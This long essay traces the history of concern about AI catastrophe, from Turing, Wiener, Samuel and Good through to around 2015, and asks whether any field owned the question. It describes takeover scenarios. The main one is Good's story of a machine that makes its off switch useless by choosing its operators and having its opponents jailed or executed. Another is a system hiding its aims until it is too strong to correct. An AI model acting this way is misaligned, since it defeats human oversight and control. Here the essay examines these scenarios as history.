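# Was AI catastrophe really an orphaned question before 2015?

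## The claim that no field was responsible, and how to test it

AI existential risk is the risk that artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. People who built and studied computers raised versions of it from the mid-twentieth century onwards, and researchers at universities, companies and institutes now work on it full time. People disagree about how seriously anyone studied it in between.

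Part of that dispute is about trust. Many AI researchers have dismissed the danger, so an outsider who takes it seriously should explain why she sets their opinion aside. One explanation is that outsiders should normally defer to experts, but before about 2015 there were no experts on AI catastrophe because no field was responsible for studying it. On this view, an outsider who reached her own conclusion was not overruling any experts.

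On this account, AI catastrophe was an orphaned question, meaning that people may have raised it but no field owned it. A field owns a question when it employs people to answer it, publishes on it regularly, teaches it and rewards progress on it. The argument rests on a historical premise, which anyone can check against the record.

### The danger in question

A superintelligence is a machine far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, gave the term its current sense. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023), a history of research on the subject, points out that he deliberately left open how anyone might build one. The statistician I. J. Good had used the phrase "ultraintelligent machine" for much the same idea in the 1960s.

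Good also supplied the idea of an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in machine intelligence that follows once machines can design better machines. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that outdoes people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and its successors could repeat the step. Whether the rise would be rapid is contested. According to Burden and colleagues, the researcher Paul Christiano objects that a slightly worse version usually comes before any new technology, especially when many people are trying to build it.

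The older literature usually calls the danger "takeover", meaning that machines come to control human affairs against or regardless of human wishes. Takeover can be sudden or gradual. In one scenario that Burden and colleagues describe, a single system quickly becomes superintelligent and seizes control. In another, governments and firms hand law enforcement, management and manufacturing to many systems that pursue slightly wrong targets, such as fewer reported crimes instead of fewer crimes. People then lose control gradually, with no identifiable moment of takeover, and may not die out. A researcher can therefore dismiss the sudden scenario as absurd without having addressed the gradual one.

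### What deference demands

*In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) makes the strictest case for deferring to experts. Gregory Lewis, a former doctor who had moved into research on global catastrophic biological risks, imagines two equally able and equally well-informed people, Adam and Beatrice, judging whether a tree is an oak. Adam puts the probability at 0.8 and Beatrice at 0.4. A stranger who knows only those two numbers, and that Adam and Beatrice are equals, does best to guess 0.6. Adam and Beatrice also know that they are equals, so Lewis thinks they should both move to 0.6. Adam can't defend 0.8 by citing his reasons about leaf shape, because that number already reflects them, so adding them would count them twice.

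The case for deferring is much stronger when a layman disagrees with a specialist. Lewis compares the layman's brain to a sundial and the specialist's to an atomic clock, because someone who can read the clock learns nothing more from the sundial. His working rule is to find the plausible expert class for a question and believe what its members agree on. If they disagree, he says, one should have little confidence in any answer.

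Lewis himself points out that the rule has a gap, since some questions have no close peers or superiors to consult. He suspects he may be the world's leading expert on how much ill health a doctor prevents over a career, simply because nobody else has looked into it, and he calls his own research area "understudied to the point of being pre-paradigmatic". He also distinguishes an absence of expertise from an error of expertise. An example of absence is that public health experts know a great deal about smoking but usually much less about nicotine on its own. A field is in error when its incentives pull its members away from the truth, which is a more serious charge and harder to prove.

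The orphaned-question argument is that no field was responsible for studying AI catastrophe. Much of its appeal is that people can make it without calling AI researchers foolish or corrupt, since they only have to say the researchers were busy with something else.

Lewis thinks the outsider should still weigh other people's judgment, though. Where a field has neglected a question, a few scattered people have usually studied it, and they probably still know more than she does. More distant experts can check parts of her reasoning. She can also ask herself whether a crowd of reasonable people would have agreed with her if they had looked into the matter. Lewis thinks that if she shows the obvious experts are unfit, the relevant experts may simply be intelligent people outside the academy who have thought about the topic a lot.

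This last point is awkward for the argument when applied to AI before 2015. It sends the outsider to the few people who had studied takeover, and gives her own reflections no special weight. She would also have to discount those people's views. Lewis gives less weight to agreement among philosophers of religion, most of whom believe in God, because believers are more likely to choose the subject. People who choose to spend their working lives on AI catastrophe presumably have a similar leaning. A modest reader can easily end up with no firm opinion. *Epistemic modesty and how I think about AI risk* goes through this exercise and reports "I really don't know" on the plausibility of catastrophe from very advanced AI.

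So the premise could be true and still support less than its users want from it. If it is false, the argument fails outright.

### Who makes the claim

The argument rarely appears whole. Writers supply pieces of it, and readers put the pieces together.

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to build advanced AI safely. His book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) asks, "When should I think that I may be able to do something unusually well?" His answer covers institutions in general, including medicine and central banking, and AI is only one application. Lewis, in a reply to a commenter, reduces the position to two claims: that the supposed experts on a fair number of questions have poor incentives to find the truth, and that an outsider can reliably tell which questions those are. He grants that the two claims together would justify challenging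 experts, but he doubts them, largely because he thinks the record of Yudkowsky's circle is bad. He does credit that circle with "one big win (re. AI), yet little else". This is a real concession from such a firm opponent, although he does not explain what the win was.

Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, comes closer to the claim in *AI Timelines*, where he asks why there isn't "a robust expert consensus on this topic, and what does that mean for us?" He takes the missing consensus as given and asks what follows from it, as the orphaned-question argument does. But his topic is when transformative AI will arrive, and a field might have no settled view on the date and still have examined the danger.

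The fullest statement from inside AI research is autobiographical. In *Facing AI extinction*, Krueger recalls that he already knew the arguments that AI systems would seek power and resist being shut down, but assumed that researchers must have good reasons not to worry. After ten years in the field, he concluded that the main reasons were "cultural and historical". Several cycles of hype had ended in disappointment, and by 2012 most researchers were working on narrower tasks such as driving and had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence. When outsiders raised the danger again, researchers dismissed it as science fiction, often without knowing the arguments. This is one man's recollection from 2023, when he had already come to believe in the danger. But it describes him treating a field's silence as its considered opinion, which is exactly the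 mistake that proponents of the orphaned-question argument warn against.

Better evidence dates from before the question became respectable, or just as it was becoming so. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, wrote on his website that control and safety were bound to "become central to AI as the field matures", and that researchers were beginning to formulate the questions. His wording implies that these issues were not yet central. The blogger Scott Alexander quotes the passage in *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (2015), a post in which he argues against a different use of expert opinion.

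Both defenders and opponents of the orphaned-question argument could quote Alexander's post. Around 2007, he recalls, people told him to come back when anyone besides internet cranks believed in AI risk. After Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk expressed concern, the objection became that no real AI expert agreed with them. Alexander answered with a list of prominent AI researchers who took the risk seriously. If his list is good, some qualified people had opinions on the question before 2015, and they did not all agree. But he also saw "less evidence than I'd like" that most AI researchers with views on the matter understood the possibility of a very fast rise in machine intelligence, or the technical work on the subject.

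In the exchange underneath it, one reader suggested that AI researchers' belief in superintelligence proves little, since optimists are more likely to enter the field. Alexander said he could accept that, provided the same people did not also dismiss outsiders as ignorant, because "otherwise you've successfully ruled out ever trusting anyone". Another reader, posting as Steve Johnson, was willing to distrust both groups. He argued that nobody could define intelligence, and so "there is no such thing as an AI expert". That is close to the premise itself, but Johnson used it against the people who were worried. A lack of experts leaves outsiders as free to dismiss the danger as to believe in it.

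### Three claims that travel together

"No field was responsible" can mean that nobody had raised the danger, that nobody was responsible for studying it, or that nobody competent had judged it. People switch between these meanings in conversation, but the evidence for each is very different.

The easiest claim to refute is that nobody had raised the danger. A single clear passage by a serious author would refute it, and Turing's remark that people should at some stage "expect the machines to take control" nearly does. But refuting this claim achieves little, because a warning doesn't show that anyone followed it up.

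The claim that nobody was responsible for studying the danger is about jobs, journals and courses. Even a dozen essays cannot refute it if their authors all went back to other work afterwards. The claim can also be partly true, since a question that three people are paid to study is less orphaned than one that nobody is, but still lacks the kind of established field that studies cancer or inflation.

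The argument really depends on the claim that nobody competent had judged the danger. Suppose no field had ever been responsible for the question, but a group of able people had studied the arguments, tried hard to find the truth and concluded that the danger was unreal. An outsider ought to give that conclusion weight even if the group then disbanded. Now suppose a field had been responsible for the question for decades and its members still disagreed. The outsider would have experts to consult but no verdict to defer to, and under Lewis's rule she should hold every answer tentatively, including her own.

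Whoever decides what counts as a field can choose a definition that gives the answer they want. In *Gregory Lewis and Oliver Habryka trusting experts*, a public discussion from 2018, the two face a similar problem when they ask who the experts on the existence of God are. Theologians say he exists, and so do most people worldwide. More intelligent people lean towards atheism, as do philosophers in general, while philosophers of religion lean the other way. Lewis warns that someone with enough freedom to choose the class of experts can reach whatever answer she started with. Likewise, a broad enough definition of "field" would include a science-fiction convention, while one that accepted only a university department of takeover studies would make every question an orphan until such a department existed. Anyone testing the claim therefore has to fix the definition before looking at the evidence.

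### Why the line falls at 2015

Around 2015, the group of people discussing AI catastrophe changed. Burden and colleagues divide the history of the subject into three eras. The first, until about 2000, was mostly speculation. In the second, from 2000 to 2014, a small number of people, most prominently Yudkowsky and Bostrom, used tools from decision theory to reason about AI systems, and the first research centres appeared. The third began shortly after Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. The book collected the previous decade's arguments and won praise from Gates and Musk. At the same time, deep learning, the training of large many-layered neural networks, was transforming AI research. Burden and colleagues link both developments to more talent and funding entering the field and to a shift from largely theoretical to increasingly empirical work, though they say only that the book's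 publicity may have contributed.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a young organisation with roots at Harvard and MIT, held a conference on the future of AI in Puerto Rico and published an open letter. Alexander records that Richard Sutton, co-author of the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning, told the conference that human-level AI had a significant chance of arriving within the lifetimes of those present. Sutton said the machines "will not be under our control" and called for social, legal, political and cultural mechanisms to ensure that things worked out well. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, the founders of DeepMind, signed the letter. When they sold DeepMind to Google the year before, one of their conditions was that Google set up an AI ethics board.

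After that winter, nobody could plausibly say that only outsiders cared. An AI researcher who dismissed the question in 2016 was disagreeing with well-known colleagues, whereas in 2005 she might never have met one who mentioned it. This is why the premise covers only the years before 2015. That date is still only a convenient cutoff, because the institutes in Berkeley and Oxford were years old by then, deep learning had taken off in 2012, and signing a letter does not immediately create a research programme.

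### How to tell whether a field owned the question

The clearest sign that a field is responsible for the question is that it has paid researchers working on it. A researcher counts if their employer would consider a year without progress on AI existential risk a bad year. This excludes a professor of robot vision who also has views about AI takeover, however good those views are.

The next criterion is a regular venue, such as a journal, conference series or recurring workshop, where authors can answer one another. A single meeting or special issue shows only a burst of interest. Without a place to reply, each writer tends to start from nothing, and the question can be raised many times without progress.

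A field that takes responsibility for a question also teaches its students a standard statement of the problem. Russell, whom Alexander quotes, compares AI with nuclear fusion, whose researchers treat containment as one of the primary problems of their field. Fusion students learn about containment from the start, rather than in a closing chapter on the social consequences of energy. The comparison is slightly unfair, since a fusion reactor that cannot contain its fuel does not work at all, while an AI system can work very well, and sell, long before anyone knows how to control a much stronger one. AI researchers were therefore not under the pressure that forced fusion researchers to take responsibility for containment.

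The last sign is criticism that later researchers have to answer. Burden and his co-authors give an example. The case for AI existential risk up to 2014 assumed that a superintelligence with almost any goal would gather resources and resist interference, because both would help it achieve that goal. Ben Garfinkel replied with an analogy. Nearly all possible combinations of open and closed windows on an aeroplane have at least one window open, yet aeroplanes fly with their windows shut because designers choose the rare combination that works. Showing that most possible AI systems would be dangerous therefore does not show that engineers would build a dangerous one. Defenders of the case now have to explain why engineers would fail to choose well. Burden and his co-authors suggest that a capable system might hide its aims until it was too strong to correct. Much of the historical question is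 whether, and where, objections and replies built on each other in this way before 2015.

All of these involve money and careers. A field can tolerate a question without rewarding the people who work on it. Andrew Davison, a professor of robot vision at Imperial College London, wrote on his website that he had taken the idea of superhuman AI very seriously since 2006. According to Alexander, he prefaced this with "At the risk of going out on a limb in the proper scientific circles". Researchers do not usually apologise before mentioning a problem that their colleagues expect them to solve. One professor's nervousness cannot represent a whole profession, but it is useful evidence because he was not trying to win an argument about history.

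Any of these signs could come from a field other than AI research. Philosophers, ethicists or a new discipline could have taken responsibility for the question, and an outsider would then have owed them deference.

### How to recognise a considered verdict

A considered verdict is a collective judgement that qualified people reach after examining the arguments on a clearly stated question.

The question has to be precise. In the 2018 discussion, Habryka passes on a complaint he had heard about Open Philanthropy's conversations with experts: an expert would say that some risk was high but, when asked whether that meant 50 per cent or 70, would say he couldn't put a number on it. Questions about AI catastrophe are even easier to confuse, because they combine at least four separate ones: whether machines will ever surpass people, when, whether they would then be dangerous, and whether anyone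 should work on the danger now. An expert who says that human-level AI is a century away has answered only the second.

The judges also have to examine the arguments, not just count opinions. A puzzle that Lewis takes from the computer scientist Hal Finney shows why. Two coins land out of sight, both heads. One person learns how the first coin fell and another learns how the second fell. Each correctly puts the chance of two heads at one half. If either had seen tails, he would have said zero, so once they hear each other's answers, both should conclude that two heads is certain. Averaging their answers still gives one half, because it discards what they jointly know. Something similar happens when a poll or a newspaper collects AI researchers' opinions without asking for their reasons. Alexander came across an expert who said that superintelligence was no great risk because smart computers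 won't create their own goals. Bostrom's worry was about a machine that faithfully pursues a goal its makers gave it, so the expert's opinion didn't address his argument.

An expert's competence has to cover the question at issue. Lewis, following a suggestion by Eric Drexler, considers astronomers who thought space travel infeasible. They agreed with the early rocket scientists about how much acceleration a spacecraft would need, but they were wrong about whether anyone could produce it, which they had no special knowledge of. AI researchers before 2015 knew better than anyone what their programs could do, but skill at building those programs does not obviously qualify someone to judge whether a machine much cleverer than its makers would stay under their control.

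The judges must be at least partly independent, or their number means little. If a hundred people estimate something separately, and their errors are unrelated, the average is typically ten times closer to the truth than a single guess, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of people. This advantage shrinks quickly when people copy each other, as in an example from Lewis that continues the story of the oak. Beatrice hears Adam's 0.8 and moves from 0.4 to 0.6. Charlie, whose own estimate is 0.4, averages it with the 0.8 and 0.6 he hears and arrives at 0.6. The three original estimates averaged about 0.53, so Adam has had more than his share of influence, though nobody did anything foolish. A profession in which most people are unworried because their teachers were unworried could look unanimous on the basis of very few actual judgements, and so could a community of worried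 people. Krueger was copying in this way when, by his own account, he assumed that others had good reasons.

A group's "no" is also weaker evidence if the group could not easily have said "yes", for instance because it would have lost funding or reputation. Lewis and Habryka disagree about how much of a group's process an outsider needs to see. Habryka gives more weight to conclusions when he knows the methods behind them, and he complains that published science usually hides how researchers came to their hypotheses. Lewis answers that a professor of international relations probably has sensible reasons even if the outsider never hears them. Lewis's argument is stronger for a field that works on the question every day, but if nobody has established that the field works on it at all, supposing that it has unseen reasons assumes the point in dispute.

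Deferring a question means judging that it can wait, which leaves open whether the danger is real. Alexander thought that most of the apparent quarrel in 2015 was about timing. As he read them, sceptics and believers both wanted a few bright people to start preliminary work and nobody to panic or ban research, but they disagreed about how soon the work had to begin. People who defer the question also assume something about how fast machine intelligence will rise, whether or not they have thought about it. "We'll deal with it when we come to it" is sound advice if the rise is slow enough for people to notice trouble and respond. If there is an intelligence explosion, it will be too late to prepare by the time the trouble shows.

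### An owned question, for comparison

The minimum wage is an example of a question with a field responsible for it. Thousands of economists are paid to do work that bears on it, and they have journals in which to publish and criticise one another. Introductory classes teach students a simple argument, that an employer forbidden to pay less than a certain wage will dismiss workers whose labour is worth less to him than that. Lewis uses the case to challenge students who think this argument settles the matter. He cites a poll of 38 American economic experts, who split about evenly on whether a minimum wage would hurt the employment of low-skilled workers but leaned towards calling it a good policy all things considered.

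These economists knew the student's argument from their first-year course, and many of them knew something that outweighed it. The pollsters had also asked about the effect on jobs separately from the merits of the policy, so an economist could expect some job losses and still support the law. The economists reached no consensus on employment, so an outsider should be unsure about it too. But she can rely on the division because it is among people who have been through the arguments, and her own few weeks of reading barely alter it.

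If researchers had dealt with AI takeover in this way before 2015, an outsider working on it alone would have been in the same position as the first-year student. People who had already rejected her favourite argument could have told her why.

Cold fusion is a less comfortable comparison. Lewis puts the probability that anyone has ever achieved it at about one in a hundred thousand, citing a strong scientific consensus and the poor standing of the dissenters. Yet in the 2018 discussion he says that physicists do not usually work on cold fusion and may know little about it; it just seems weird to them. The consensus he defers to therefore includes many people who never looked into the question. It may well still be right, since physicists know a lot about ordinary fusion and can apply that knowledge to cold fusion. An AI researcher who found takeover too weird to examine might make the same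 argument, but to support it he would have to say what he knew about ordinary programs that also applied to machines more capable than himself.

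## Warnings by Turing, Wiener, Good and later AI pioneers, 1951 to 1993

In 1960 Arthur Samuel, an AI researcher at IBM, argued in the journal *Science* that ordinary programs show what to expect of cleverer ones. He had written a program that learned to beat him at draughts (checkers), and he explained why such programs gave no reason to fear that machines would escape human control. He was replying to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who had raised that fear in the same journal four months earlier. Before Wiener, Alan Turing had told British radio listeners in 1951 to expect machines to take control, and the statistician I. J. Good had written in 1959 that machines might exterminate the human race.

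### Turing's two broadcasts

Turing had designed one of Britain's first electronic computers and was working with another, at Manchester University, when he gave two radio talks on thinking machines. In one of them, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, he began from the idea that a digital computer is a universal machine, which can do the work of any rival calculating machine if given the right program. He argued that if the brain is also a sort of machine, a suitably programmed computer will behave like a brain. If a machine can think, it might think better than people do. Even if people kept it in its place, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", Turing thought they should feel "greatly humbled" as a species.

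Turing compared this danger with the theoretical possibility that pigs or rats could overtake humanity. He said nobody worries about that because people have lived beside these animals for so long without seeing them grow much cleverer. He thought the danger from machines was "much closer" and, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years. He called it "remote but not astronomically remote", and thought it could reasonably make people anxious.

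Turing gave the other talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (c.1951), on a BBC discussion programme where a panel responded to the week's guest. This time he asked listeners to assume that intelligent machines were possible and consider the consequences. He said the machines would before long "outstrip our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's satirical novel of 1872.

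This inference has a gap, because a machine can be cleverer than people without wanting control of them or having any means of getting it. Turing offered neither a motive nor a mechanism, and he did not suggest that anyone should prepare. He expected opposition from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs, and told them they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying.

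*Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) describes the series that included the first talk. Five British computer pioneers spoke on the Third Programme, a highbrow service that drew about 90,000 listeners to a typical broadcast. The mathematical physicist Douglas Hartree said that a machine carries out its instructions "literally and blindly". He cited the nineteenth-century mathematician Ada Lovelace, who held that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do. Max Newman, Turing's colleague at Manchester, had reservations about this claim because even a programmer cannot always predict how a program's calculations will go. Turing rejected the claim, saying that a machine certainly does what people order, but they may give the order without knowing what will follow from it.

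Jones found only one review of Turing's talk. Martin Armstrong, writing in the BBC's weekly magazine *The Listener*, disliked the idea of a thinking machine because he thought it misused the word "think". He added that the idea did not frighten him.

### Whether Turing meant it

Some scholars think Turing was joking. Jack Copeland, who edited a collection of his papers, called the vision of machines taking control "comic-strip stuff". Diane Proudfoot argued in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2015 that Turing was poking fun at the fear of runaway machines, although she detected a "serious edge" in his humour.

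*Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence* (Oxford University Press, 2018) makes a similar case, starting with journalists in the 1940s who warned that electronic brains would reduce people to "degenerate serfs" or wipe them out. Some found a pilot version of Turing's own computer almost as frightening as the atom bomb. Turing enjoyed deflating such excitement. In 1949 he told *The Times* that a machine might well write a sonnet, but that another machine would appreciate it better. If he was also joking in 1951, he used the pig and the rat to make the alarmists look silly, and mentioned Butler to signal that listeners shouldn't take the rest literally.

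The quotations behind this reading are selective. Turing called the prospect "remote", but in the same sentence he said it was not astronomically remote and spoke of anxiety. He mentioned the pig and the rat, but then explained why machines were the more serious case. The reference to *Erewhon* comes from the other talk.

Turing had also been saying much the same thing for years. In a 1947 lecture to mathematicians, he predicted that the experts who planned a computer's work would refuse to hand that work over to the machine and would defend themselves with "well chosen gibberish". In a 1948 report for his employer, he listed people's unwillingness to admit that humanity could have a rival as the first objection to machine intelligence. He found this unwillingness as much among intellectuals as among other people, remarked that intellectuals "have more to lose", and dismissed the objection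 as purely emotional. In a philosophy journal in 1950, he called it the "heads in the sand" objection: the consequences would be dreadful, so let us hope that machines cannot think. He now expected it to be quite strong in intellectuals, because they value the power of thinking more highly than other people do.

Turing aimed much of his mockery at people who denied that machines could think because they would dislike the result. He could make fun of them and still believe his own forecast. A friend from Cambridge recalled that with him "jest and earnestness were often closely intermingled".

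He probably did believe it, though he became more cautious about dates. In the May talk he thought that by the end of the century a machine might answer typed questions so well that a questioner would struggle to tell it from a man. A year later he said that passing his test would take at least a hundred years. He never seems to have thought of takeover as a problem for somebody to solve. Proudfoot even suspects that Turing would almost have welcomed the lesson in humility. A founder of computing foresaw takeover, but his talks contain no plan for studying it.

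### Wiener's literal-minded machines

Wiener, a professor at MIT, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and scholars of computer ethics later also counted him as a founder of their subject. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) gave a much fuller argument than Turing's.

Wiener began with the popular belief that machines cannot be original because nothing comes out of a machine that someone has not put in. People infer from this that a machine must always remain subject to its maker, who can change its course at any time. Wiener rejected both the belief and the inference, using IBM's draughts-playing machines as his main evidence. A simple game-playing machine scores each legal move using fixed weights for such things as pieces gained and freedom of movement, then plays the move with the highest score. A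 learning machine also periodically reviews its past games and works out which weights would have fitted the wins best. After ten to twenty hours of play and training, such a machine could beat the person who had programmed it, and opponents found its tactics original. Wiener concluded that these machines "most definitely escape" from the completely effective control of their makers.

Wiener next argued that people might be able to understand everything a machine does, but only after it has acted. Their criticism would then come too late, as when a driver reacts only after the car has hit the wall. People also need information before they can intervene. Wiener compared people without it to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but send him no signals about his position, so he cannot stand up. The operators of a very fast machine might have a working off switch and not know until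 too late that they should use it.

Delay would matter less if the machine were pursuing what its makers really wanted. Wiener's gravest example of a machine with the wrong goal is one that learns when to launch a nuclear war. Its makers would have to train it on war games, because enough real wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning differed from what the country actually wished for, the machine might win on points while sacrificing everything people cared about, including national survival. In a less serious example, a bottle factory is programmed for maximum productivity, and its owner goes bankrupt because he learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

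Wiener noticed that old stories about magic have the same structure. In W. W. Jacobs's *The Monkey's Paw*, a man wishes for £200 and gets exactly that, as a payment from the factory whose machinery has just killed his son. Wiener expected similar results in real life whenever people try to achieve something through an agency "essentially foreign" to them.

He also thought it was contradictory to want a slave who is clever enough to be useful but completely obedient, because "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". Clever Greek slaves, he supposed, must often have managed their duller Roman masters. Wiener wrote that the takeover Butler had imagined came nearer as machines grew more capable.

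The argument does not establish a risk of takeover as easily as this suggests. The owner of the bottle factory could have noticed the problem by counting the bottles in his warehouse. A badly specified goal threatens a nation only if people give the machine control of something as fast and destructive as nuclear weapons, and they can decline to do so. Wiener himself thought the brain would long remain better than any machine at some level of thinking. But unlike Turing, he had described a way for people to lose control of machines that have no malice and are not especially intelligent.

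### Samuel's refutation

Samuel, who knew the draughts program better than anyone, denied that it supported Wiener's conclusions. His reply appeared in *Science* on 16 September 1960, and Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* reproduces its core. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie", does not work by magic and has no will, and that nothing comes out of it that has not been put in, apart from the occasional malfunction. Any intentions it seems to have, he argued, are the programmer's, either specified in advance or derived from those by rules the programmer also specified. Samuel said that a machine can do nothing until it has been told how to proceed, and that anyone who disagrees must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

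Samuel's claim that machines have no will counts against Wiener's comparison with slaves, who resist because they want something for themselves. It does not count against the examples of the bottle factory and the war game, where the machine wants nothing and does exactly what its instructions require.

The claim that nothing comes out which nobody has put in is true in the sense that a program and its data together determine what the machine does. But Wiener was worried about unforeseen results, and a programmer can put something in without knowing what it will lead to. Newman and Turing had both made this point on the radio nine years earlier.

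Samuel comes close to conceding Wiener's point when he mentions derived intentions. A machine told to maximise output may, by following its rules, adopt further aims that its programmer never considered, and it does not help the programmer that these aims derive from his instructions.

The choice Samuel offered at the end would not have troubled Turing, who based his whole case on the assumption that the brain is a sort of machine. Samuel found that assumption absurd, and much of the quarrel is about it.

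Samuel's claim that machines have to be told how to proceed was better supported. It was a fair description of computers in 1960, and it explains why he was not afraid of his own program, the most impressive learning program of the day. The program could adjust its weights, but it could not set itself any task other than playing draughts. However, Samuel had to assume that later and much more capable programs would need the same detailed instruction in order to apply his claim to the machines Wiener feared.

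Even so, this was a serious exchange. A leading AI researcher answered a clearly stated warning under his own name, in one of the world's main scientific journals, and gave reasons that readers could check. So not every expert before 2015 ignored the argument. But he was giving his own considered opinion, not the field's, and no panel or professional body joined him in it.

Neither Samuel nor Wiener changed his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) told social scientists that AI was "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Wiener developed his worry in *God & Golem, Inc.*, which MIT Press published in 1964, the year he died. According to Brain Pickings, a website about books and ideas, it won him a posthumous National Book Award. The general public was also familiar with the worry. Burck (1964) opened *Will the computer outwit man?*, a feature in *Fortune*, with Frankenstein's monster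 and the sorcerer's apprentice, a fable that Wiener had also used.

Two decades after the exchange, Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, found another of Wiener's papers level-headed, unlike the 1960 article. Computers were by then taking over many tasks that people had thought only humans could do, and Samuel expected that this would have made Wiener's "obsession with the dangers of automation" much worse. He does not seem to have considered that this progress might support Wiener's concerns.

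### Good and the intelligence explosion

Good, who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, wrote a research report for IBM in 1959, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*. Muehlhauser (2012) quotes its main passage in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early writing on the danger. Good wrote that once people had designed a good enough machine, they could set it to design a better one, and an "explosion" would follow. Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and people would no longer need to work. The result might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled things. He said the important thing was to "give them the aim of serving human beings".

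Turing had assumed that machines would keep improving after they caught up with people. Good gave a reason they would, and he also saw that the outcome depended on the machines' goals.

Good worked out the steps in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay in *The Scientist Speculates*, a 1962 anthology of half-finished ideas that he edited. The essay starts from evolution, which took billions of years to produce a human baby, though creatures in human form existed for only about a million of them. Good inferred that nearly all the difficulty lies in the early stages, and that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. With many times the money, engineers could then build one with the intelligence of a baby, and with a little more they could match the baby Newton and go beyond him. They could educate this machine, teach it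 how it worked and ask it to design a larger and much cheaper one. Science would then advance far faster than it ever had.

The weak step is the one from the baby to Newton. Good assumed that the time evolution took is a guide to what engineers will find hard, and that nothing special happens as a brain gets bigger. But in his notes he considered that a brain with too many neurons might be impossible to organise and become "mentally unbalanced", as firms and countries can grow too large. This would explain why genius is sometimes close to madness, though he preferred other explanations for this link, such as the bad treatment that many geniuses and madmen receive in childhood. He also thought it "odds on" that machine intelligence had no ceiling. If it had one, he said, the best hope for explosive progress would be breeding cleverer people.

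Another of the book's editors cautioned that some problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would make little progress on them for a long time. The editor's example was psychical research, but this is a sensible objection to any argument that cleverer machines would lead directly to rapid discovery.

Good also discussed the cliché that a computer does only what its programmers tell it to, "except when it goes wrong". Samuel had just used almost the same words against Wiener. Good thought the cliché was becoming less convincing, because programs had begun to prove theorems in ways their programmers would not have thought of. To prove that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, one program compared the triangle with its mirror image and found that the two matched. Some people also objected that a machine could not have motives because it felt neither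 pleasure nor pain. Good replied that a homing missile behaves as if it had a motive.

Good's 1962 essay will disappoint anyone looking for an early safety researcher. He no longer mentioned extermination, and worried instead about overpopulation, unemployment and war between rival machines. To prevent such a war, he proposed a single machine under the United Nations. He thought that if America and Russia each built one, the two machines would probably hold a summit by satellite link and decide to merge. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978 and said that it would be "cheap at the price".

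Takeover comes up again, in half a sentence, in I. J. Good's 1965 paper, which made the idea famous. In a passage quoted by Burden and colleagues, Good argues that an ultraintelligent machine could design its own successors, so the first one is the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is circular, because relying on the machine to explain how to control it is safe only if people already control it well enough to trust its answer.

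### The off switch and the association

By 1970 Good had thought harder about how to control such a machine. Some people had suggested keeping a hand on its power supply, but Good told a story about how the machine could make this useless without touching the switch. People take the machine's advice because the advice is good. It recommends who should operate it and suggests paying them well. It chooses older men, who do not fear losing their jobs, and later replaces them with robots. It arranges for people to ridicule its opponents as "Ludditeniks", and finally has them jailed or executed. Good concluded that people must watch the "motivation" of machines as carefully as they watch that of politicians.

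Wiener's operators don't use the switch because they realize too late that they need to, whereas Good's may realize in time, but the machine has already chosen who the operators are. Good's story works only if the machine has long-term aims and understands people well, and Samuel would not have accepted either assumption. But the story explains why being able to switch a machine off is different from being free to do so, and each step depends on something people already do for advisers they trust.

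In the same paper, *Some Future Social Repercussions of Computers*, Good argued that even if an ultraintelligent machine was unlikely to arrive soon, its effects would be so enormous, "good or bad", that it was not too early to think about it. He wanted people to have thoroughly discussed the implications and safeguards by 1980, and he called for "an association" to consider the matter. Of all the early authors, he came closest to asking a field to take responsibility for the question.

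Probably no one founded the association. Muehlhauser, who was looking for such developments, records the proposal but no result, and the earliest organisation in the history by Burden and colleagues is Yudkowsky's, from 2000. AI researchers did meet in 1972 to discuss long-term dangers, and a letter by John McCarthy survives from that year, but a single meeting is much less than Good had asked for.

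Good returned to the subject in 1982, two years after his deadline. He wrote that philosophers had failed to settle ethics in 2,500 years, so one approach that "cannot be ruled out" was to build the ultraintelligent machine first and let it solve their problems. This is hard to reconcile with wanting the safeguards discussed in advance. It is also circular in the same way as the proviso of 1965, because anyone who asks a machine what it ought to value is already trusting it to answer honestly.

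### Later warnings, 1966 to 1993

Few people joined Good in these years, though some added new arguments. In 1966 a writer named Cade, whom Muehlhauser quotes at length, explained why governments might hand over power willingly. He argued that a state that builds a superhuman machine will want its advice on policy. Restricting what the machine may know would make the advice worse, but without restrictions the machine would in effect run the country. A country that accepts this will outdo those that refuse, so the others must eventually do the same or submit. Cade expected the process to end in one authority ruling the whole Earth. Unlike Wiener, he had an answer to the objection that we can simply decline to put machines in charge.

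Julius Lukasiewicz took up Good's term "ultraintelligent machine" in *The Ignorance Explosion* (1974). He wrote that human survival might depend on building such a machine early, or that the machine might take over and make people redundant. He doubted that anyone with merely human intelligence could predict which would happen.

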